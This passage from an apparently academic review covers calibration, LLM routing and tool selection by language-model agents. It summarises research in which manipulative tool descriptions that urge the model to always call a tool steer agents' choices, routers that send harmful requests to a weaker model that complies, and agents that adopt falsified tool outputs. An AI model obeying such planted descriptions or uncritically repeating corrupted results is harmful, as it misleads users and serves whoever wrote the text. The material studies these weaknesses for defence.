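A calibrator can also become unreliable on the same questions if the agent changes. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, trained calibrators on a language model's runs, then applied them to a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning and tools. The discrimination of the calibrator from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* fell from 76.5% to 67.5%. That of a calibrator based on the model's internal activity fell from 74.5% to 49.1%, which is no better than guessing. Two methods that depend less on the details of the run did not have this problem, and one improved from 62.7% to 68.9%.

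The researchers then tested whether the unfamiliar runs caused part of the loss. They selected questions on which the old and new versions of the agent got the same tool results and gave the same final answer, so correctness was also the same. Some loss remained, and replacing the new version's reasoning with the old version's recovered 11% to 52% of it for three calibrators that use internal activity.

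This experiment separates the two kinds of error more clearly than the others do, because the questions and answers stayed fixed while the runs became more or less like the calibrators' training data. But it tested only trained calibrators, so it doesn't show that an agent's own stated probabilities would become less reliable in the same way. The problem resembles the one with initiation sets that fell behind an improving skill, except that here the calibrator has to interpret a new style of reasoning as well as rely on old outcome labels.

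Ren and colleagues adjust the calibrator without new outcome labels. They stop a run just before its final answer, generate five short answers and measure how much the answers agree. Agreement predicted correct answers about equally well before and after the further training. The adjusted method had an average discrimination of 72% over four sets of questions, compared with about 64% for the calibrator of Zhang and colleagues. It can't detect an error that all five answers share, and the ensembles in robot planning have the same limitation.

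### Training the agent's own estimates

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself to state better probabilities. The agent, built on a small language model, carried out household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld and gave its chance of eventual success at every step. For a stated probability c and an outcome Y of 1 or 0, part of its reward was

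1 − (c − Y)²

If the true probability of success is p, this reward averages 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when the stated probability c equals p. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time gets 0.84 on average if it states 20%, but 0.48 if it states 80%.

Training lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The average estimate fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always estimated 6% would have had almost no calibration error.

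Discrimination also improved over the first three steps, from 69% to between 74% and 79%, compared with 71% for an agent trained only to write its estimates in the right format. The agent mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. Hathidara found no detectable improvement over the untrained agent when comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Such estimates are therefore more useful for deciding whether to start or delegate a task than for deciding whether to abandon an attempt that is going badly. In TextWorld, another text-based environment, training did make the agent better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task during the early steps. The agent trained separately for each environment, so the results don't show whether its estimates would be reliable in a new one.

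*Critic Experience Bank* (2026) avoids retraining by storing the agent's past steps and whether each was productive. Before each new step, the system retrieves similar cases and gives them to a language model, which estimates the chance that the step will help. On four benchmarks, the method reduced calibration error by up to 54% compared with the best other training-free method. It depends on finding similar past cases, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment is less likely to have.

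## Experiments on how language-model agents choose and trust tools and other models

An agent built on a language model can pass part of a job to a search engine, a program that runs code or another language model. It has to decide which tool or model to call, and then whether to believe the result. Only the first decision corresponds to a selector choosing a skill. Experiments that feed an agent wrong results test the second decision and don't measure how well it chooses. An agent could pick a poor search engine but notice that its answer makes no sense, or repeat a rare wrong answer from the most reliable one available.

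### How a router predicts which model will succeed

A router is a selector that sends each request to one of several language models. The usual purpose is to save money, because small models answer many questions as well as large ones do. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, give the rule as

argmax over m of (r̂(x, m) − λ · ĉ(x, m))

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, between 0 and 1, if model m answers request x, ĉ is the estimated cost in dollars, and λ sets how much cost matters. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̂ estimates the probability of success, like a robot's skill-value estimate.

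Suppose a router scores each model by its estimated success rate minus λ times its cost in dollars. A large model has an estimated success rate of 0.90 and costs 2 cents, while a small one has 0.80 and costs 0.1 cents. With λ = 2 the scores are 0.86 and 0.80, so the router picks the large model. With λ = 10 they are 0.70 and 0.79, so it picks the small one. But if the small model's true success rate on this kind of question is only 0.50, its true score is 0.49, and the router should have picked the large model, assuming the large model's estimate is accurate. Because the rule subtracts cost, the estimates must get the difference between success rates right, as well as the order.

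One simple way to get the estimates is to run every model on thousands of questions and record the rewards and costs. A text encoder turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and questions with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For a new question, the router finds the 100 recorded questions with the closest embeddings and averages each model's results on them. These records are more complete than a robot's because every model has attempted every question, including those a router would never have sent to it.

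RouteLLM, a 2024 system, instead learned from comparisons to predict the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) describe its data as 80,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples. A win probability differs from a probability of success because one answer can win on style when both are correct, and one can still win when both are wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated win probability therefore doesn't show whether the weak model would have been good enough.

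### Questions of a kind the router has not seen

Torti and colleagues used two collections of recorded results. RouterBench covers 11 models and 34,771 questions from seven sources, and SPROUT covers 13 models and 43,887 questions from six sources. The sources include school mathematics, programming and multiple-choice exams. They trained the router on all but one source and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each source. They averaged the score, reward minus λ times cost, over 13 values of λ.

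| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Nearest neighbours, text encoder | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Weighted sources, text encoder | 0.701 | 0.760 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden states | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| Weighted sources, hidden states | 0.716 | 0.777 |

The nearest-neighbour router with an ordinary text encoder did no better than sending every question to the model with the highest average score on the training questions at that value of λ. On familiar sources, more than 95% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own source. When that source was missing, about 80% came from a single other source, which was rarely the one whose records best predicted how the models would differ. The router always averages the 100 nearest neighbours, however distant they are.

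The weighted-sources method first estimates how much a question resembles each training source. If the estimate is 60% for one source and 40% for another, the method scores a model as 0.6 times its average on the first plus 0.4 times its average on the second. This ignores differences between questions within each source, but it prevents a single misleading group of neighbours from determining which model is chosen.

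For the last two rows of the table, Torti and colleagues replaced the text encoder's embeddings with a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a question. Neighbours then shared the question's answer format, multiple-choice or free-form, much more often (almost always on RouterBench, up from 76%). Restricting the text encoder's neighbours to the same format recovered about 92% of the improvement on RouterBench but only 27% on SPROUT, so format explains part of the gain.

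On RouterBench, replacing only the cost estimates produced about 89% of the improvement, so much of it had little to do with predicting success. On SPROUT, the reward estimates mattered more. When λ was 0, so that only answer quality counted, no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar sources. To beat it, a router has to find questions on which that model fails and a generally weaker one succeeds. Each model had answered each question only once, so some of those cases may have been due to chance, which no router could predict.

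Other trained routers have done worse than a fixed choice. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), two existing routers averaged 44.6% and 52.5% on three unfamiliar tasks, compared with 64.5% for always using the largest model. They also spent less, so they may have deliberately given up some accuracy to save money. But saving money can't explain why they scored 25.0% and 22.2% on one of the tasks, a set of factual questions, when the smallest and cheapest model scored 27.5%, although the differences are small. The paper's own router averaged 66.1%. Like a robot, it learns only from the result of the option it picked, so incomplete feedback doesn't necessarily make a router generalise badly.

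### Routing by topic instead of difficulty

A router can also make mistakes on familiar kinds of question. Kassem and colleagues collected easy problems that a weak model answered as well as a strong one, and measured how often each router sent them to the strong model. They tested three versions of RouteLLM, with GPT-4o as the strong model, and two commercial routers from Amazon, which choose between other pairs of models.

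| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode | Simple maths | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language-model classifier | 92% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Amazon, Meta models | 32% | 24% | 70% | 69% |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 30% | 7% | 64% | 10% |

The RouteLLM versions sent nearly all code and mathematics to GPT-4o, even tasks as simple as adding a few numbers. An estimate can be calibrated for programming questions as a whole without distinguishing easy ones from hard ones, like the estimator that gave clear and cluttered counters the same 70%.

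Kassem and colleagues compared their questions with RouteLLM's training data and concluded that the benchmark was not out of distribution, so this error is different from the misleading neighbours above. Sending easy problems to GPT-4o wastes money but doesn't produce wrong answers, because GPT-4o can solve them too. The results for harmful requests are more worrying. Two of the RouteLLM versions sent over 90% of these requests to the weak model, Mistral-7B in that test, which complied with every one. GPT-4o refused the same requests unless the attacker used an elaborate persuasion technique. A router that predicts which answer people will prefer does not separately estimate which model will refuse.

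### Choosing from a written description

Most agents with tools have no trained router. The developer puts each tool's name, description and list of inputs into the language model's context, and the model writes the name of the tool to call. In SayCan's terms, the agent has a relevance score for each tool but no success estimate to multiply it by. Any information it has about a tool's reliability comes from its general training, the tool's description or earlier results in its context.

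Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much the wording of a tool's description affects whether models use it. They gave a model a request and two copies of the only tool that could fulfil it. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80% of cases and the second in 14% (it sometimes called both), while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B never used the second. The researchers then edited one description and tested the tools in both orders to cancel out this preference for the first.

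The single edit with the largest effect was a sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective one for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy in 78% of cases and the original in 11%. Across ten models, the figures for edits of this kind were 82% and 7%. GPT-4.1 also used a copy described as actively maintained about four times as often as the original. References to famous companies had a smaller effect on GPT-4.1 and almost none on Qwen2.5-7B.

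In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) used real services from a marketplace instead of copies. They assembled ten groups of five services that do the same job, such as weather forecasting, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They measured the share of choices that would have to change to make the distribution even. For example, if a model chooses the five services 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time, this share is 30%. For the seven main models, it was 25% to 37% for services and 17% to 50% for positions in the list. Most of the models favoured the same services.

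Similarity between the request and a service's description was the best predictor of a model's choice, but all the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Exposure during training also affected the choice. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on text about one service, that service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. The text described the service but gave no evidence that it worked better than the others.

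Their remedy is to have a small language model remove the tools that can't do the job, and then have the agent pick one of the rest at random. In tests, over 99% of the tools the model kept were suitable, and it kept 89% of the suitable ones. Random choice is fair to the providers, but it is a poor policy if the tools differ in reliability. If one tool works 95% of the time and another 60%, random choice would succeed 77.5% of the time, while a selector that knew the success rates would succeed 95% of the time.

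Developers can also describe tools' reliability in the prompt. In Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools*, the designers gave each tool a penalty (called a "cost") that was higher if it performed inconsistently, was hard to debug or needed complicated inputs. The language model proposed up to four solutions, added up the penalties for each and chose the solution with the lowest total among those it expected to be accurate. On questions of medium difficulty, the average penalty of GPT-4-Turbo's solutions fell from 25.1 to 13.5. It hardly changed on the hardest questions, which the designers expected opaque tools to handle best. This is evidence that a model will act on written information about reliability, but the designers set the penalties by judgement, not by counting successes. If a forecasting tool were given data unlike its training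 data, its penalty would stay the same until someone edited the formula.

Written descriptions do have an advantage over learned estimates when a new option arrives, because there are no records of it yet. *Router-R1* (2025) trains a router that reads descriptions of the available models. Adding two models that the router had never used, along with their descriptions, improved performance without further training. The router had learned how to use descriptions in general, but its estimates of the new models could only be as good as their descriptions.

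### Recorded success rates and a lesson from bad luck

Testing whether an agent chooses a tool more often than its success rate warrants requires tools with known, unequal success rates. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) set up 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools that cost the same. The agent could read a log of 180 to 365 past runs for each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%. Nakayashiki tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

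Some agents write a lesson after each run and read it before the next. Nakayashiki studied this kind of memory by scripting a previous run in which the better tool failed by chance, and having a model write a lesson from it. A new session of the same model was then given the log, the result of the previous run and one note, and named the tool it would call first.

After reading about a failure of the better tool, the models named the worse tool in only 0.4% of cases when given an irrelevant note. They named the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given a lesson written from that failure, although the lesson added no evidence. If a tool has succeeded in 270 of 300 runs, one more failure only lowers its success rate from 90.0% to 89.7%. If the tools' success rates differ by 30 percentage points, choosing the worse one in 11.6% of cases lowers overall success by about 3.5 points.

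Part of the effect may be reasonable, because the agent could have read a recent failure as a sign that the tool was broken. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and there the lesson raised the rate of wrong choices by about 4 percentage points more after a failure than after a success. In the tasks without that statement, the difference was 18 points. Six models showed a clear effect, while for the five Claude and GPT models any effect was below 10 points.

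When the instructions for writing lessons asked the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, wrong choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. When the instructions were the same after successes and failures, and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change, wrong choices fell to 3.1%.

The tools' success rates stayed fixed throughout, so Nakayashiki did not test whether an agent would switch after a tool really became worse. An agent should switch in that case, but not after a few chance failures by a tool whose success rate is unchanged. Suppose the tool with 270 successes in 300 runs breaks and starts failing every time. A selector that uses the whole log needs about 150 failures before its estimate drops below 60%. If it uses only the last 20 runs, it needs about seven. But the estimate's standard error while the tool is working is then 6.7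 percentage points instead of 1.7, so the selector would react to more chance failures.

*RATED* (2026) addresses tools whose reliability changes over time. Its selector chooses tools by how well they match the request and how reliable they have been, and it learns from whether each call succeeds. Choosing by description alone leaves out this estimate of success. As with a robot's rejected skills, the agent has to try a rejected tool occasionally to find out whether it has become reliable again.

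### Believing a wrong result

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, studied what happens after the call. They gave 14 models one tool at a time and changed its results:

- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to contain a false but plausible answer, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
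- **Sub-agent.** The agents had to summarise documents by calling a second language model, which returned five sentences on each one. The researchers replaced a main claim with a false one.
- **Code executor.** The agents had to evaluate arithmetic expressions. The researchers scaled every number in the output up or down by a factor of between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

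The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer contained the false content. The override rate is the same measure, counted only on questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

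In a smaller test, the newer and stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also adopted about half of the false search results. They adopted 33–40% of the false results that contradicted an answer they had given correctly without the tool.

Adopting a false result can be reasonable. Suppose an agent answers correctly 55% of the time from memory and a search engine is right 94% of the time, with independent errors. When exactly one of them is right, it is the search engine in about 93% of cases, so the agent should normally give up its own answer. This policy is sensible in ordinary use but would do badly in an experiment that falsifies every relevant result.

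The implausible results are harder to defend. When the search results gave an answer that belonged to an entirely different question, so that the German chancellor was "11", agents still adopted it in 12.6% of cases. When the code executor's output was wrong by a factor of between about 2 and 101, they adopted it in 24.5%. The way the result arrived also mattered. In a test with six models, agents adopted 40% of the wrong numbers that came from a tool call, but only 2% when the user supplied the same output. (The agent's access to the tool also differed between these conditions.)

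Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted the code executor's wrong number, and in most of those runs their reasoning also contained the correct number. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user.

### Instructions and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tried three additional instructions on six of the models. The table shows how often the models adopted false results and, in brackets, their accuracy when given correct results.

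| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare results with own knowledge | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

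Telling agents to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption of wrong results most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject correct information. Verification helped less in those two cases and did not clearly reduce accuracy, but it requires more calls and can help only if another call can reveal the error.

They also attached reliability labels to the false search results and told the agents to take the labels into account. The agents adopted 70.3% of the results labelled "Low" and 74.9% of those labelled "High". With numerical labels, the rates were 71.5% for a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95. An agent that took these numbers literally would treat the two cases very differently, at least on questions it could answer itself.

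In Nakayashiki's experiment, by contrast, models nearly always followed the recorded success rates unless a misleading lesson interfered. The tasks may explain the difference, because Nakayashiki's agents only had to compare two named tools, while the search agents had a specific, plausible answer and no other source. The two experiments also used different models. Still, a developer who adds accurate reliability estimates to an agent's context can't assume that the agent will use them equally well for choosing a tool and for judging its results.

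Even the best further training method, which rewarded a model for preferring answers that resisted false results over answers that accepted them, lowered adoption of false search results by only 1 to 5 percentage points. A simple classifier could tell correct from corrupted code executor output almost perfectly in three models, using their internal activity after the first result. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same kind of altered arithmetic, so it may not recognise other errors.

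### When no tool would be better

Whether an agent should call a tool depends partly on what it does with bad results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agents with correct evidence, misleading evidence and no evidence, keeping the prompt and available actions the same. HotpotQA scores measure the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and FEVER scores are the percentage of claims that the agent correctly classified as true, false or unverifiable. The last column, calculated from these scores, gives the share of runs with misleading evidence at which the tool stops being worth calling, if every other run gets correct evidence.

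| Model and task | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |

Llama-3.1-8B can answer so few questions by itself that calling even a very unreliable search tool is worthwhile. GPT-4o, however, does worse than it would with no evidence if it overestimates the tool and calls it when more than about a fifth of runs will be misleading. The tool's success rate alone is therefore not enough for the selector, which must compare how well the agent does with and without the tool's results.

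These break-even shares apply to evidence that stays misleading for the whole run. When Qwen2.5-7B received one misleading result and later searches returned correct ones, its HotpotQA score was 39.1, close to its score when all the evidence was correct. An agent can also sometimes detect misleading evidence early. A simple classifier that used features such as the word overlap between the question and the first search result had a discrimination of 80% for Qwen2.5-7B and 85% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, rejecting the evidence helps only if the agent has a good alternative, and Llama-3.1-8B mostly did not have one.

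### What tools do to confidence

An agent may become more confident just because it has used a tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one with instructions for using a tool, and one trained to use it by reinforcement learning. The table shows their average confidence on questions all three got wrong, so lower is better.

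| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a program that fails produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question.

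This explanation is plausible, but the two tools were also tested on different kinds of questions, factual for search and mathematical for code. Confidence on the mathematical questions was already 97% without a tool, so it had little room to rise. The model was also still far too confident when it used code, with confidence close to 90% on answers that were all wrong.

Xuan and colleagues trained agents to state a confidence q with each answer and rewarded them for being both correct and well calibrated. One existing reward gives a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between q and that score. An agent that states 0% confidence gets 0 whether its answer is right or wrong, so it can answer wrongly without a penalty. With this reward, the 3B model's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from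 43% to 22%.

Their new reward keeps right and wrong answers apart:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁ · (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂ · q²

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, the agent maximizes its average reward by stating a probability of q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)). When β₁ = β₂, this equals p, the true chance of being right.

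On a set of factual questions the agents had not trained on, this training lowered the calibration error of three small models from 0.61 to 0.19, from 0.44 to 0.15 and from 0.29 to 0.11. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Discrimination improved by about six points in each model, so the agents had learned more than just to state lower confidence. A version trained for code also became better calibrated, but its calibration error on the difficult AIME problems was still above 0.5. The training changes how confident the agent is in an answer it has already produced, which could help a selector decide whether to consult another model, but it doesn't teach the agent which tool to call first.

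### How close the comparison with robot skills is

A router's estimates are much like a robot's estimates of skill success. They come from recorded successes and failures, and the router extrapolates from these records when a new kind of question arrives, as a robot's Q-function does with a tipped block. They can also go out of date, just as a robot's estimates do when a skill changes. While testing tool choice, Blankenstein and colleagues got strangely variable results from DeepSeek and found that the provider had replaced the model between runs without notice. A router with records of the old model would have kept using them.

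Nothing in a robot's success estimate really corresponds to a tool description. Changing a few words in the description can alter the agent's choice even though the tool works as before, and the description's author may want the agent to choose that tool. SayCan's relevance score is a closer parallel because it also comes from a language model. SayCan's plan lists a failed grasp as completed, which is a robotic example of misplaced belief.

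The experiments with the largest effects provide little direct evidence that agents over-trust the options they choose. Faghih and colleagues used two copies of the same tool, so choosing the advertised one could not reduce success. Yang and colleagues gave agents a single tool for most tasks, so the agents had no better one to choose. The clearest cases of over-trust are the two trained routers that did worse than the cheapest model on unfamiliar factual questions, and the agents that switched to a tool with a worse record after reading a misleading lesson. Only the routers' mistake involved unfamiliar requests. Repeating Faghih and colleagues' experiment with an advertised copy that fails more often, particularly on one kind of request, would test whether agents keep choosing a tool after its results contradict its description.
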